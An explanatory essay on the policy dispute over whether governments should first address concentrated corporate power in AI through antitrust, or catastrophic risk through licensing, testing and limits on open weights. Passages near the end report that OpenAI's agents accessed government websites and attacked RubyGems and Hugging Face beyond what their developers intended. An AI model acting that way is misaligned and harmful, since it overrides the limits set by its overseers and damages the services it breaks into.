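# Antitrust or catastrophic-risk policy first: the dispute over concentrated power in AI

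## What the dispute is about

People who work on AI policy disagree about which danger governments should deal with first. Some point to the power of the few companies that design the chips, rent out the computing power and train the most capable models. Others point to catastrophic risk, the risk that AI will cause mass harm through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Loss of control, or "rogue AI", means AI systems that pursue ends their developers did not intend and escape correction. Many competition scholars and advocacy groups want governments to start with corporate power. Their main legal tool is antitrust law, also called competition law, which prohibits cartels, abuse of monopoly power and mergers that harm competition. People with differing political views also argue that rules against catastrophic risk would entrench the same few firms.

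### Two claims

Writers often conflate two claims. The *priority claim* is that concentrated corporate power is a greater danger than catastrophic risk, so policy should address it first. The *side-effect claim* is that policies against catastrophic risk make concentration worse. The usual example is licensing, which requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing a model. A large company can pay the lawyers and testers needed to get a licence, but a start-up may not be able to.

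The priority claim is a comparison of two harms, while the side-effect claim is a prediction about what a rule will do to a market, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Suppose economists showed that licensing would halve the number of firms able to train a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability available at the time). That would be a serious drawback of licensing, but it would not show whether an oligopoly is worse than an engineered pandemic.

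Someone can hold the priority claim alone. A person who fears the power of Google or Nvidia may think that safety rules don't harm small firms if they apply only to the largest developers, and may even welcome the rules as a curb on those developers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, do not rank the two dangers, but their reasoning shows how someone could hold this position. They argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower cost than several can. Because competition will not constrain such a firm, they want regulators to hold it to quality standards, including safety, much as they do a public utility.

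One can also accept the side-effect claim without the priority claim. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued for government oversight of frontier models because they could cause severe harm to the public. It also warned that licensing could centralise power in the companies that hold the licences, but treated this as a risk to manage rather than a reason to leave frontier models unregulated. The economist Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, which came out two months apart.

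### The AI supply chain

How concentrated AI looks depends on which layer of its supply chain one examines. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, count five layers: chips, cloud computing, data, models and the products that reach users.

Most developers train and run their models on graphics processing units, chips that perform thousands of calculations at once. By 2025 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for these chips, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti, with gross margins above 70%. Part of its hold comes from CUDA, the software programmers use to work with Nvidia's chips. CUDA comes only with those chips, so customers who switch to another chip also have to switch tools. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Narechania (2025), in *The AI Technology Stack*, names two other firms that dominate production: TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and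 ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

Few AI developers own all the processing power (compute) they need to train and run their models, so most rent some of it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have nearly three-quarters of the global cloud market. Leaving one of these providers can be expensive, partly because of egress fees, the charges for moving data out.

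Data is less concentrated. Developers at first relied on text and images that anyone could collect from the web. Gambacorta and Shreeti expect companies with private data, such as Google with Gmail or Microsoft with LinkedIn, to gain an advantage as that supply runs short. They add that extra data may bring diminishing returns.

The model layer is the hardest to judge. Gambacorta and Shreeti found over 300 foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) on the market, but only a handful of firms producing the leading ones. Vipra and Korinek explain that the leading firms might remain few because training costs a great deal while serving one more user costs very little, so a firm's average cost falls as it grows. They expected intense competition among less advanced models, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

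The last layer consists of chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. New companies can enter this layer easily, but ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024.

A firm that is strong at one layer of the AI supply chain can use that strength at another. Google, for instance, sells cloud computing, holds data on its users, trains models and puts them into products that bring in more data. Competition scholars therefore study the whole chain. This is also why two people can disagree about whether the industry is competitive, if one is thinking of chips and the other of chatbots.

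### What antitrust law forbids

The Department of Justice enforces the Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest American antitrust statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring cases against the same conduct under its own statute.

The text of Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade", but the Supreme Court decided long ago that only unreasonable restraints are unlawful. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which means they look at the facts of the market and ask whether the agreement does more harm than good to competition. But as the FTC explains, fixing prices, dividing up markets and rigging bids are illegal "per se", and courts accept no justification for them. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and an individual up to ten years in prison.

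If two AI developers agreed on subscription prices, they would commit a per se offence. If they agreed on a common test for whether a model can help make a bioweapon, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. An agreement to delay training more capable models is harder to classify because it limits rivals' output, as a cartel does, but its stated purpose is safety. This uncertainty led to the 2026 request for an antitrust exemption, which is legal protection for specified cooperation between rivals.

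Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation, which a single firm can commit. According to the FTC, a company may have a monopoly and charge high prices without breaking the law. It breaks the law when it gains or keeps its monopoly by unreasonable methods, such as shutting out competitors. So a developer that came to dominate AI because its models were better would have done nothing illegal, however much power it had.

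Merger control lets the government act before a deal does harm. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and companies must notify the government before large deals. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes a current case, Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The Department of Justice is examining whether the deal could tie those developers to Nvidia's chips. The deal would normally escape review in the European Union, because Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million is too small to meet the EU's turnover test.

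Because of these limits, some scholars want more than antitrust. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue for combining antitrust enforcement with structural rules (which might, for example, bar a cloud company from owning a model developer), utility-style regulation and public provision of resources such as compute.

### Policies against catastrophic risk

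"Safety regulation" covers rules that require quite different things of a company, and the side-effect claim is much more plausible for some than for others. Anderljung and colleagues discussed most of the types that still matter.

Disclosure duties are the lightest. A developer must tell the government what it is building, what risks it has found and what accidents have happened, and the law may protect employees who report problems. The main drawbacks are paperwork and the risk that sensitive information leaks.

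Mandatory testing goes further. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to test each model before release to establish which dangerous capabilities it has and how reliably it does what people intend, with outside experts checking the work. The results would determine how the developer may release the model. A chatbot that can answer school biology questions needs no special restriction, but a model able to design a new pathogen and order its manufacture should stay unreleased, and its developer should consider deleting it. A supervisory authority could fine companies that break such rules or bar them from the market.

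Licensing appeals to people who fear irreversible harms because a firm needs a licence before it acts, while fines come only after a breach. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely, similar to the approval a new drug needs before sale, from a licence to develop one at all. They saw a case for the development licence because thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release, and because companies use models internally long before the public does. But they thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023. Licensing is also the most worrying of these policies for competition, because a firm that cannot get a licence cannot enter the market.

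Any of these duties can come with a threshold, a level of compute, spending or revenue below which the rule does not apply. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) used in training. A compute threshold is simple, developers can tell in advance whether a model will exceed it, and anyone who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply. But algorithms improve, so the same compute produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed threshold gradually exempts models of the kind it was meant to cover. Legislators have since written thresholds into statutes.

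The last type is a limit on open weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards. Once the weights are public, it can do neither, and other people can train the model further. Anderljung and colleagues noted that someone could push an open model from below the threshold to above it, and suggested minimal requirements for open release starting at a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. Safety and competition conflict most over this type of limit, because open-weight models are also one of the main checks on the leading firms. Vipra and Korinek recognised both effects of open release.

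### How the argument began

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. When a senator asked which rules he would make, he first proposed a new agency that would license the development of models "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke the safety standards (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He also proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. In his written statement he was a little looser, and asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" (Altman 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). The reception was friendly, and the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs" (Understanding AI, *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*).

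The objections came up at the same hearing. Senator Cory Booker said that corporate concentration in technology terrified him. Altman replied that only a small number of companies would be able to build leading models, and that this had dangers but also benefits, since there would be fewer companies to watch. Gary Marcus, a scientist, supported a new agency but warned of regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. He said the rules might be so burdensome "that only the big players can do it". Altman had just raised this risk, and had said the pressure should fall on OpenAI and Google, not on start-ups or open-source projects.

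Critics nevertheless charged that the incumbents were asking for a moat, a barrier to keep rivals out. The charge was more persuasive because a leaked memo by a senior Google engineer, which Vipra and Korinek discuss, had claimed that same month that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barrier to entry, and a licensing regime could create one. Anderljung and colleagues published more detailed proposals in July. Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though the paper proposed measures against capture, such as a waiting period before regulators may go to work for the companies they regulated.

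The evidence on motive is thin. Marcus, a critic of the company, vouched at the hearing for Altman's sincerity. Two years later, Fortune (2025) reported, Altman was back before the Senate asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". That would be odd if he had wanted a licensing regime to protect the company from competitors, unless he no longer needed one. The side-effect claim does not depend on motive, because a rule can shut out new firms even if its sponsors honestly believe in it.

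### Three positions

Supporters of the antimonopoly position accept the priority claim. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that monopoly in AI distorts markets, hampers innovation and concentrates private power. Not all supporters accept the side-effect claim, and certainly not as an argument against regulation in general. US Vice President J.D. Vance has complained that "excessive regulation" keeps new firms out. An essay for the LPE Project, a forum for legal scholars, responds that leaving the national champions unregulated would neglect competition itself.

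Vance's complaint belongs to a second camp, which accepts the side-effect claim and denies that AI has a monopoly problem that needs new rules. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025) that rivalry is intense at every layer. Some antitrust officials agree in part. In *Antitrust and AI* (2025), FTC Commissioner Holyoak described fierce competition between model developers and opposed rules that dictate in advance how a market should look, but she expected those developers to face pressure to consolidate.

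Those who put catastrophic risk first reject the priority claim, usually because a catastrophe can't be reversed, while a court can break up a monopoly later. Many of them concede some of the side-effect claim. Anderljung and colleagues proposed pairing licensing with powers against abuse of market dominance and with subsidies for smaller developers. They are close to this camp, although they also wanted urgent action on the harms of existing AI. Vipra and Korinek don't fit neatly into any of the three positions because they want antitrust enforcement and safety standards at the same time.

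## The case that concentrated corporate power is the main danger

Two research and advocacy groups, the AI Now Institute in New York and the Open Markets Institute in Washington, make the antimonopoly case most fully. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, makes much the same case, as does Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and heads the messaging service Signal. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson offer a historical version.

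People who see concentrated corporate power as the main danger argue that a few companies own what anyone needs to build advanced AI, so they can set terms for other firms and decide what kind of AI to develop. These companies also turn their wealth into political influence and use it to keep regulation weak. This harms workers, news publishers, users and democratic institutions. On this view, most of the harms that people blame on AI come from the structure of the market, so governments should address that structure first.

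### What owning the inputs allows

In *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the AI industry "foundationally reliant" on resources that a handful of big technology firms own and control. The institute's 2025 landscape report, *Artificial Power*, found largely the same companies leading the industry: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI relied on backing from Microsoft, and Anthropic on backing from Amazon and Google, though both had looked like challengers.

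In a conversation with the economist Paul Krugman (2026), *Lina Khan on AI and More*, Khan explained how control of one layer of the supply chain spreads to others. Some layers tip towards a single winner, for instance because each new user makes a service more useful to the others. Unless the law makes the winner serve everyone on equal terms, the winner can favour its own products in the next layer and deny rivals what they need. A cloud company that rents computing power to a model developer while selling a competing model is well placed to do this. The Open Markets Institute's *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a 2024 report with the software company Mozilla, named the tactics to look for: exclusive partnerships, self-preferencing (favouring one's own products on one's own platform) and control of inputs such as compute. Khan said the FTC had heard complaints of this kind about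 Nvidia and the cloud companies, but these came from other firms and were not findings.

Ownership also affects what developers build. Whittaker made this argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), and the AI Now Institute adopted it. Around 2012, researchers discovered that existing algorithms performed far better with much more data and computing power. The big technology firms had plenty of both and hired the people who knew how to use them. University researchers who wanted to work on the leading systems came to depend on those firms for access, money or jobs. People in the field came to treat bigger systems as better ones, which suited the companies that owned the data centres. Khan also sees a conflict of interest, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power and so earn more when models use it inefficiently. She saw a warning in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that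 shocked Silicon Valley in early 2025 with a model that rivalled American ones and used computing power far more efficiently.

But bigger models really were better, as AI Now concedes in its account of 2012, so the field could have moved toward them without the companies steering it to suit their interests. DeepSeek also complicates the argument. It suggests that the American firms had neglected efficiency, but also that an outside company could come close to the frontier without their resources.

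In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson draw on history to argue that new technology does not automatically enrich most people. Medieval lords and monasteries took most of the gains from better mills, and in Britain real wages barely rose in the first decades of industrialisation. Workers gained later, when they had more bargaining power and new machines created new tasks for them. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that today's technology leaders are steering AI towards automation and surveillance rather than tools that make workers more productive.

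This history supports the claim that powerful people choose the direction of technology, but it gives less support to the claim that monopoly is the problem. Britain's early cotton mills were numerous and competed hard, yet their workers' wages stagnated. The workers lacked power over their employers, and competition among many mills did not give it to them.

### Why open models may leave power where it is

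*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), by David Gray Widder, Whittaker and West, disputes the argument that open-weight models prevent monopoly because anyone can download them. The paper starts with the meaning of "open". Someone who has the source code of an ordinary open-source program can study it, change it and run it on a laptop. AI developers use "open" for very different things. Meta released the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive licence but not the training data, while the non-profit EleutherAI published its data and code as well as its weights.

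They argued that even the most open release offers only some transparency and the chance to reuse a model and build on it. It does not supply the computing power to train a rival model or serve millions of users, or the labour of the people who label data and rate a model's answers. Developers mostly work with programming tools that came out of large companies, such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow. A start-up that builds a product on a free model still has to reach customers, often through a platform that one of the same companies owns.

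A company can even gain power by giving a model away. Outsiders find the model's faults and improve it for free, and what they build tends to fit the company's systems. Companies have also cited openness when asking lawmakers to exempt them from regulation. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) extended the argument to two letters from within the industry that seem to contradict each other, and concluded that both lead to the same future.

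The argument is convincing for chips and cloud computing. A company that switches from ChatGPT to a free model still needs hardware to run it, very likely Nvidia's. The argument is less convincing for the models themselves, and some of the antimonopoly camp disagree with it there. Khan told Krugman that open models can contribute to more competition, and Krugman observed that customers who were spending too much on American models were turning to Chinese ones. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, has cited the threat from open models as a reason to distrust what the leading labs ask for. If free models take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, those two companies have less power over prices, even if the companies that rent out the servers have more.

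### From market power to political power

This argument depends mostly on the claim that economic power becomes political power. If that claim is false, a monopoly in AI is a familiar kind of economic problem and could not plausibly be as serious as a catastrophe.

The AI Now Institute's most detailed example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. OpenAI lobbied against it fifteen months after Altman told the Senate that regulation was essential. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for the state's "innovation economy", and he vetoed the bill in 2024.

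AI Now also argues that the policies that did go ahead tied governments closer to AI companies, because nearly all the resulting work was voluntary and led by the industry. In 2023 the British and American governments founded AI safety institutes to test advanced models. Concern about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) drew in philanthropists as well as officials. Companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic helped to set or carry out the institutes' tests. In AI Now's account, officials came to accept that they should regulate AI in step with the industry and with its experts in the lead.

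AI Now cites two documents, an announcement by Scale AI and a government notice of research agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. They show that the institutes worked with the companies, but not that the companies weakened a test or suppressed a result. The institutes had no legal power to demand access to a model, so they had to ask for it. AI Now objects to that dependence, but so do many people who worry about catastrophic risk, and a law with binding duties would end it.

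Later events fit the argument better. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch, and President Trump signed it too. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Under it, the companies regulate themselves with the president's endorsement. The signing came days after OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

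Still, it isn't clear whether the AI industry has power over the administration or the other way round. Khan told ABC News (2026), *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26*, that the FTC's current chair takes his orders from the president, and guessed that reported investigations of AI companies might be a way for the administration to keep political leverage over them. If she is right, the companies need the president's favour and can lose it. An industry that dictated policy would also have had the antitrust cases against Google and Meta dropped. AI Now acknowledges that the Trump administration kept them going, although it thinks the motive was anger about censorship.

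It is also unclear how much market concentration affected the outcome of SB 1047. Large parts of the technology industry opposed the bill, and many rich, competing firms can lobby through an association just as well as a monopolist can. Concentration probably helps, because a few firms can more easily agree on what to ask for and each keeps more of the benefit. But breaking up the largest firms would not remove the industry's wealth or politicians' fear of losing the industry to another state or country. AI Now and Open Markets show that AI companies have a great deal of political influence, but they mostly assert, rather than show, that a less concentrated market would disperse it.

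### Who bears the cost

The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) traces many problems to monopoly, including misinformation, the decline of journalism, low pay for creative work, the exploitation of workers and consumers, surveillance advertising and threats to security. Narechania and Sitaraman make the more modest claim that monopoly can "facilitate downstream harms to users". A monopoly may make a harm worse without being its source, and the problems on the institute's list vary a good deal in how far monopoly causes them.

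News is the antimonopoly side's best example. Google's search engine used to send readers to other websites. Now, as Khan describes it, Google often keeps readers on its own page with an AI summary of those websites, and the publishers who paid for the reporting lose the visits. Publishers can't easily turn to another search engine because Google dominates search, and in 2024 a federal court ruled that it had maintained that monopoly illegally. If there were several search engines of similar size, publishers could hold out for better terms.

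Privacy only partly supports this argument. Khan said that the FTC had seen service providers change their terms to let them train models on people's existing emails and documents. Customers with years of correspondence in one account find it hard to leave, which makes it easier for the provider to do this. But the FTC responded by warning that such retroactive changes could be illegal, which is a matter of consumer protection and would apply equally to a small provider.

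For workers, the connection with the AI market is looser. The AI Now Institute warns that companies can use detailed personal information to set individual prices for customers and individual wages for workers. In June 2026 a Consumer Reports investigation found that Uber and Lyft often quoted customers different fares for the same ride at the same time. Uber and Lyft hold the power in that case, and they would hold it whether they bought their software from a monopolist or from one of many vendors.

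AI Now uses "concentration of power" to mean both a few suppliers' control over the AI industry and the advantage that AI gives to whoever deploys it, such as an employer over an employee or a welfare agency over a claimant. It has collected more than a decade of evidence for the second, much of it from before ChatGPT. A competitive AI industry might increase that advantage, since cheaper tools would reach more employers. They would also reach more fraudsters, such as those who clone a grandchild's voice to extract money from a grandparent. Under Khan, the FTC was receiving more and more complaints about this crime.

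So the argument's final step, that market structure causes AI's other harms, holds for news, partly for privacy and hardly at all for fraud. A government could break up every dominant firm in the supply chain and still have most of those harms to deal with.

### Why they rank it above loss of control

Open Markets comes closest to an explicit ranking. It wrote in November 2023 that because regulators have limited resources, they should set "a clear hierarchy of goals" and concentrate on threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions. It called the harms of AI "real and urgent". Two weeks earlier, in London during Britain's AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris had said that existential threats demanded action, but so did threats "currently causing harm". AI Now cites her speech with approval and argues that in practice existential concerns overshadowed material ones and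 drew attention away from enforcing existing laws.

Several writers revived this argument in September 2026, when warnings from current and former Anthropic employees that AI could kill everyone spread widely. Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption makes people overlook data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Others doubted the motives behind the warnings. O'Sullivan (2025) had already written in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the story of an inevitable, godlike AI casts its tellers as the only people who can keep humanity safe. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were burning through money. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed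 the labs' request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Khan gives a different reason, that existing law already covers dangerous AI. On television in October she listed product liability, consumer protection, tort law, public nuisance and anti-hacking laws. She said that if a company's agents repeatedly hack other people's servers and it keeps developing them in the same way, it has a malfunctioning product, and the product's novelty does not exempt the company from the law.

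Khan has also proposed using competition law against the race dynamic, in which rivals cut safety effort because each fears being overtaken. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) reports that she pointed to a 1934 Supreme Court decision, *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.* The defendant sold children sweets with an element of gambling, and competitors with more scruples lost business. The court held that the FTC could treat this as an unfair method of competition, even though it was not a crime. By analogy, an AI company that takes a dangerous shortcut, knowing that its rivals may feel forced to follow, could be breaking the law today. Nobody has tested this theory on an AI developer. In proposing it, Khan accepts that competition without rules can make companies less safe.

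Critics of concentrated corporate power also believe that companies which answer to nobody won't build safely. Khan points to Boeing, which bought its last American rival, McDonnell Douglas, in the late 1990s. She thinks the lack of competition "probably played a role" in later fatal failures of its aircraft, though she also blames a change in the company's culture. She cites Meta, which concealed evidence that its products harmed children, as proof that the industry can't regulate itself. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute argues that monopoly, once locked in, would undermine safety "for decades to come".

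Concern about concentrated power is also why proponents want officials to act quickly. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2023), Khan urged officials not to repeat the "hard-learned history" of letting a few companies take over the internet. In *AI and Market Concentration*, von Thun, Radsch and Nie reject waiting to see how the market develops. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a financial crash might not help either, because dominant firms could absorb their failing rivals, as happened with the railways.

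### Whether the ranking follows

There is little evidence for the complaint that existential risk crowds out other concerns. In 2023 and 2024, when existential risk supposedly dominated policy, antitrust enforcement was more active than it had been for decades. The FTC under Lina Khan investigated partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and the Justice Department won its search case against Google. Congress might have passed a privacy law if fewer senators had been worrying about extinction, but it had already failed to pass one for years before they began to worry.

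A harm that is happening now is a reason to act, but a later danger can deserve priority if it is much larger or if the defences take a long time to build. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at more than 10 percent. If the chance is anywhere near that and the danger is a few years off, the expected harm is far greater than any ordinary harm from monopoly. The antimonopoly writers therefore need to show that the chance is far lower, or that reducing corporate power is one of the best ways to prevent the disaster.

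Proponents of this view say little about the probability of extinction. Bedoya called extinction a "hyperbolic strawman". Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*, and recommends established methods of risk assessment. Asking for evidence is reasonable, but a lack of proof doesn't show that the risk is low. Executives' motives don't settle the question either, just as cigarettes would still cause cancer if a tobacco company exaggerated their dangers to keep out competitors.

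Events have also made it harder to call loss of control hypothetical. In 2025 AI Now wrote that AI systems often failed at basic tasks in real use, and it dismissed arguments about "hypothetical worlds". By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked two software services, RubyGems and Hugging Face, as well as entering the government websites. No one died, and an agent that breaks into a server is very different from one that nobody can stop. But the agents did things their developers did not intend, and Khan now discusses these incidents as facts.

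Her legal argument works well for incidents of that size, because the victim sues, a regulator imposes a fine, and the company has a reason to take more care. It fails for a harm so large that the company could never pay for it, or one that leaves nobody to sue. When Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay at least $12 billion over products that harmed children, Kak herself told Democracy Now!, in *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), that society can't rely on fines or lawsuits "after harms have already transpired". Her point about social media applies even more strongly to an engineered pandemic.

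Structural remedies take even longer than lawsuits for damages. The Justice Department sued Google over search in 2020, won in 2024 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. AI Now thought the decision misjudged generative AI. If loss of control is likely within a few years, a similar case against an AI company would probably end too late to affect that risk.

The best defence of the ranking rests on political power. The usual objection, that monopoly is reversible and catastrophe is not, assumes that courts and agencies will still be able to act. If the leading companies gain enough influence to choose their regulators, concentrated power becomes hard to reverse too, and the government loses the means to impose safety rules on them. The industry's defeat of SB 1047, a safety bill, fits this account well. On this reasoning, governments need to curb corporate power early so that they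 can still control AI later. But the argument depends on how fast each danger develops, and Open Markets and AI Now have not tried to show that political capture will become irreversible before AI becomes uncontrollable.

These critics of corporate power do not oppose safety regulation. Reports listed in the AI Now Institute's *Research Archives* cover the national security risks of weak AI safety frameworks and how AI agents that defend computers can make cyberattacks worse. The institute called SB 1047 a narrow, baseline measure and blamed the industry for fighting it. It attacked another California bill, SB 813, because companies could have certified their own models as safe and then used the certificate to defend themselves against lawsuits. It also argues that well-made rules help new firms enter a market, while Vance and others see rules only as a burden.

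Those who see concentrated corporate power as the main danger want more regulation, with less of it in the companies' hands. The first priority of *Confronting Tech Power*, as set out in NISO's *AI Now 2023 Landscape Report (Policy)* (2023), was to make companies demonstrate that they are not doing harm, so that the public would not have to find the harm afterwards. Requiring a licence to release a frontier model would also put the burden of proof on companies.

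## The case that AI markets are competitive and safety rules are the threat

Free-market think tanks, technology investors and some developers of open models object to putting that burden on companies. They also fear that a few firms will control AI, but they expect government to be the cause. They argue that competition restrains today's leading companies, and that a licence or a compulsory test would weaken it by keeping new rivals out. Neil Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (2025), he called overregulation the biggest threat to competition in AI.

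### Why a large market share may not last

Economists call a market contestable if the threat of new entrants restrains its leaders. Even a company with 90% of such a market has to keep its prices low, because raising them would let a newcomer take its customers. In its pure form, the idea applies only where a newcomer that leaves the market can recover what it spent to enter. The market for frontier models fits this condition badly, since a developer that spends a billion dollars training a model nobody wants can't get the money back.

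The think tanks therefore rely on an older idea from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought new products matter more to competition than lower prices. In his account, a company wins a market with an invention, earns monopoly profits for some years, then loses the market to the next invention. High entry costs are less of an obstacle in this kind of competition, because investors will pay them for a chance at those profits.

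The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, applied this idea to AI in *Key Takeaways From My Congressional Testimony* (2025). Two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, lead the model layer and face competition from both start-ups and giants such as Google and Meta. ITIF adds that each earlier wave of technology, such as search or social media, produced another rich company that wants to win the next one. More firms can therefore compete in AI than could in the 1990s, when Microsoft and Intel dominated personal computing.

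The law professor Jonathan Barnett gives the historical evidence in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). People once thought Nokia and BlackBerry were unbeatable in mobile phones, but the iPhone and Android made both insignificant within a few years. Barnett also cites Facebook, which 71% of American teenagers used in 2014–15 and 32% used in 2022. But in the same surveys Instagram, which Facebook had bought in 2012, rose from 52% to 62%. Because regulators allowed that purchase, the company kept many of the users Facebook lost, which is a reason for stricter merger control.

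Chilson also argues that if one layer of the AI supply chain lacks competition, its customers have a reason to enter it themselves. He cites reports that OpenAI wanted to raise $7 trillion to develop its own chips and computing power, and argues that Nvidia was cutting the cost of training models because it saw this danger. The mechanism is real, and Google and Amazon do design their own chips. But Nvidia can't be very worried about a threat that costs trillions of dollars to carry out.

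ITIF cites companies' planned investments for 2025, including $100 billion by Amazon and $75 billion by Google, as proof of a thriving industry. Chilson concedes that such rivalry "raises the bar", since companies must keep investing heavily to remain competitive. The figures are good evidence that a few very rich companies compete hard, but poor evidence that a new company could join them.

### Why antitrust action looks premature

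The argument over enforcement has centred on partnerships such as the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. Typically, a cloud company supplies money and computing power, and the developer gives the cloud company shares and part of its revenue, and commits to using its cloud. Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, told Congress that such deals might tempt cloud companies to limit access for start-ups they haven't partnered with.

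Khan's account of power spreading from one layer to the next is a version of what lawyers call monopoly leverage. Chicago school economists attacked that theory decades ago, arguing that a monopolist can usually collect its whole monopoly profit in the first market and so gains nothing by shutting rivals out of the second. Later economists found exceptions, such as when a rival in the second market might grow into a threat to the monopoly in the first.

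Barnett thinks the partnerships fall outside the exceptions. Most developers deal with several platforms, so no single cloud company can cut them off. Anthropic, for example, has backing from both Amazon and Google, though that doesn't make it fully independent of them. Barnett sees the deals as a division of labour in which platforms supply capital and computing power while developers supply expertise. The deals lower the barriers to entry, because a start-up could never begin if it had to build its own data centres.

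The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre sceptical of antitrust intervention, argues that regulators who act too early could block efficient deals by mistake. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, on its blog Truth on the Market, describes a "preemptive approach" in which regulators presume that certain practices harm competition and make large companies prove otherwise. The centre argues that nobody can reliably tell an exclusionary deal from an efficient one early in a market. It also points out that OpenAI, not one of the older giants, is the most visible leader in consumer AI. If regulators stop Google or Amazon from making deals with start-ups, they may be protecting OpenAI from the companies best able to challenge it.

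That last argument is good and counts against any rule that treats every deal by a big company as suspect. The argument about mistakes is weaker because delay can be a mistake too. ITIF's own model of good enforcement is the government's 1998 case against Microsoft, which aimed to stop the company from suppressing the early web. The government could not wait for proof that Netscape, the maker of the leading web browser, would have transformed computing. ITIF objected in 2025 that no pending case accused a technology giant of using monopoly power to stifle AI. The Justice Department's review of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face now raises roughly that concern.

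Few of these writers want to abolish antitrust. ITIF explicitly rejects abandoning it and wants enforcers to use existing law against proven misconduct. The writers disagree about copyright. Barnett wants stronger enforcement against AI developers, while Chilson warns that weakening fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, would deter developers "without deep pockets".

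### How safety rules might create an oligopoly

Chilson bases his case against regulation on a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Established firms have more at stake in a rule than any single customer, so they lobby harder and shape it to keep rivals out. Chilson adds that compliance costs burden small firms most. He counted more than 900 AI bills in state legislatures in early 2025 and asked Congress to override the restrictive ones.

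He also asked Congress to limit developers' liability when someone else misuses their models. Khan, by contrast, relies on product liability and tort law to make AI companies careful. A limit would shelter OpenAI at least as much as a start-up. Under Stigler's theory, that should make people suspicious of it, because firms can use political influence to escape laws as well as to obtain them.

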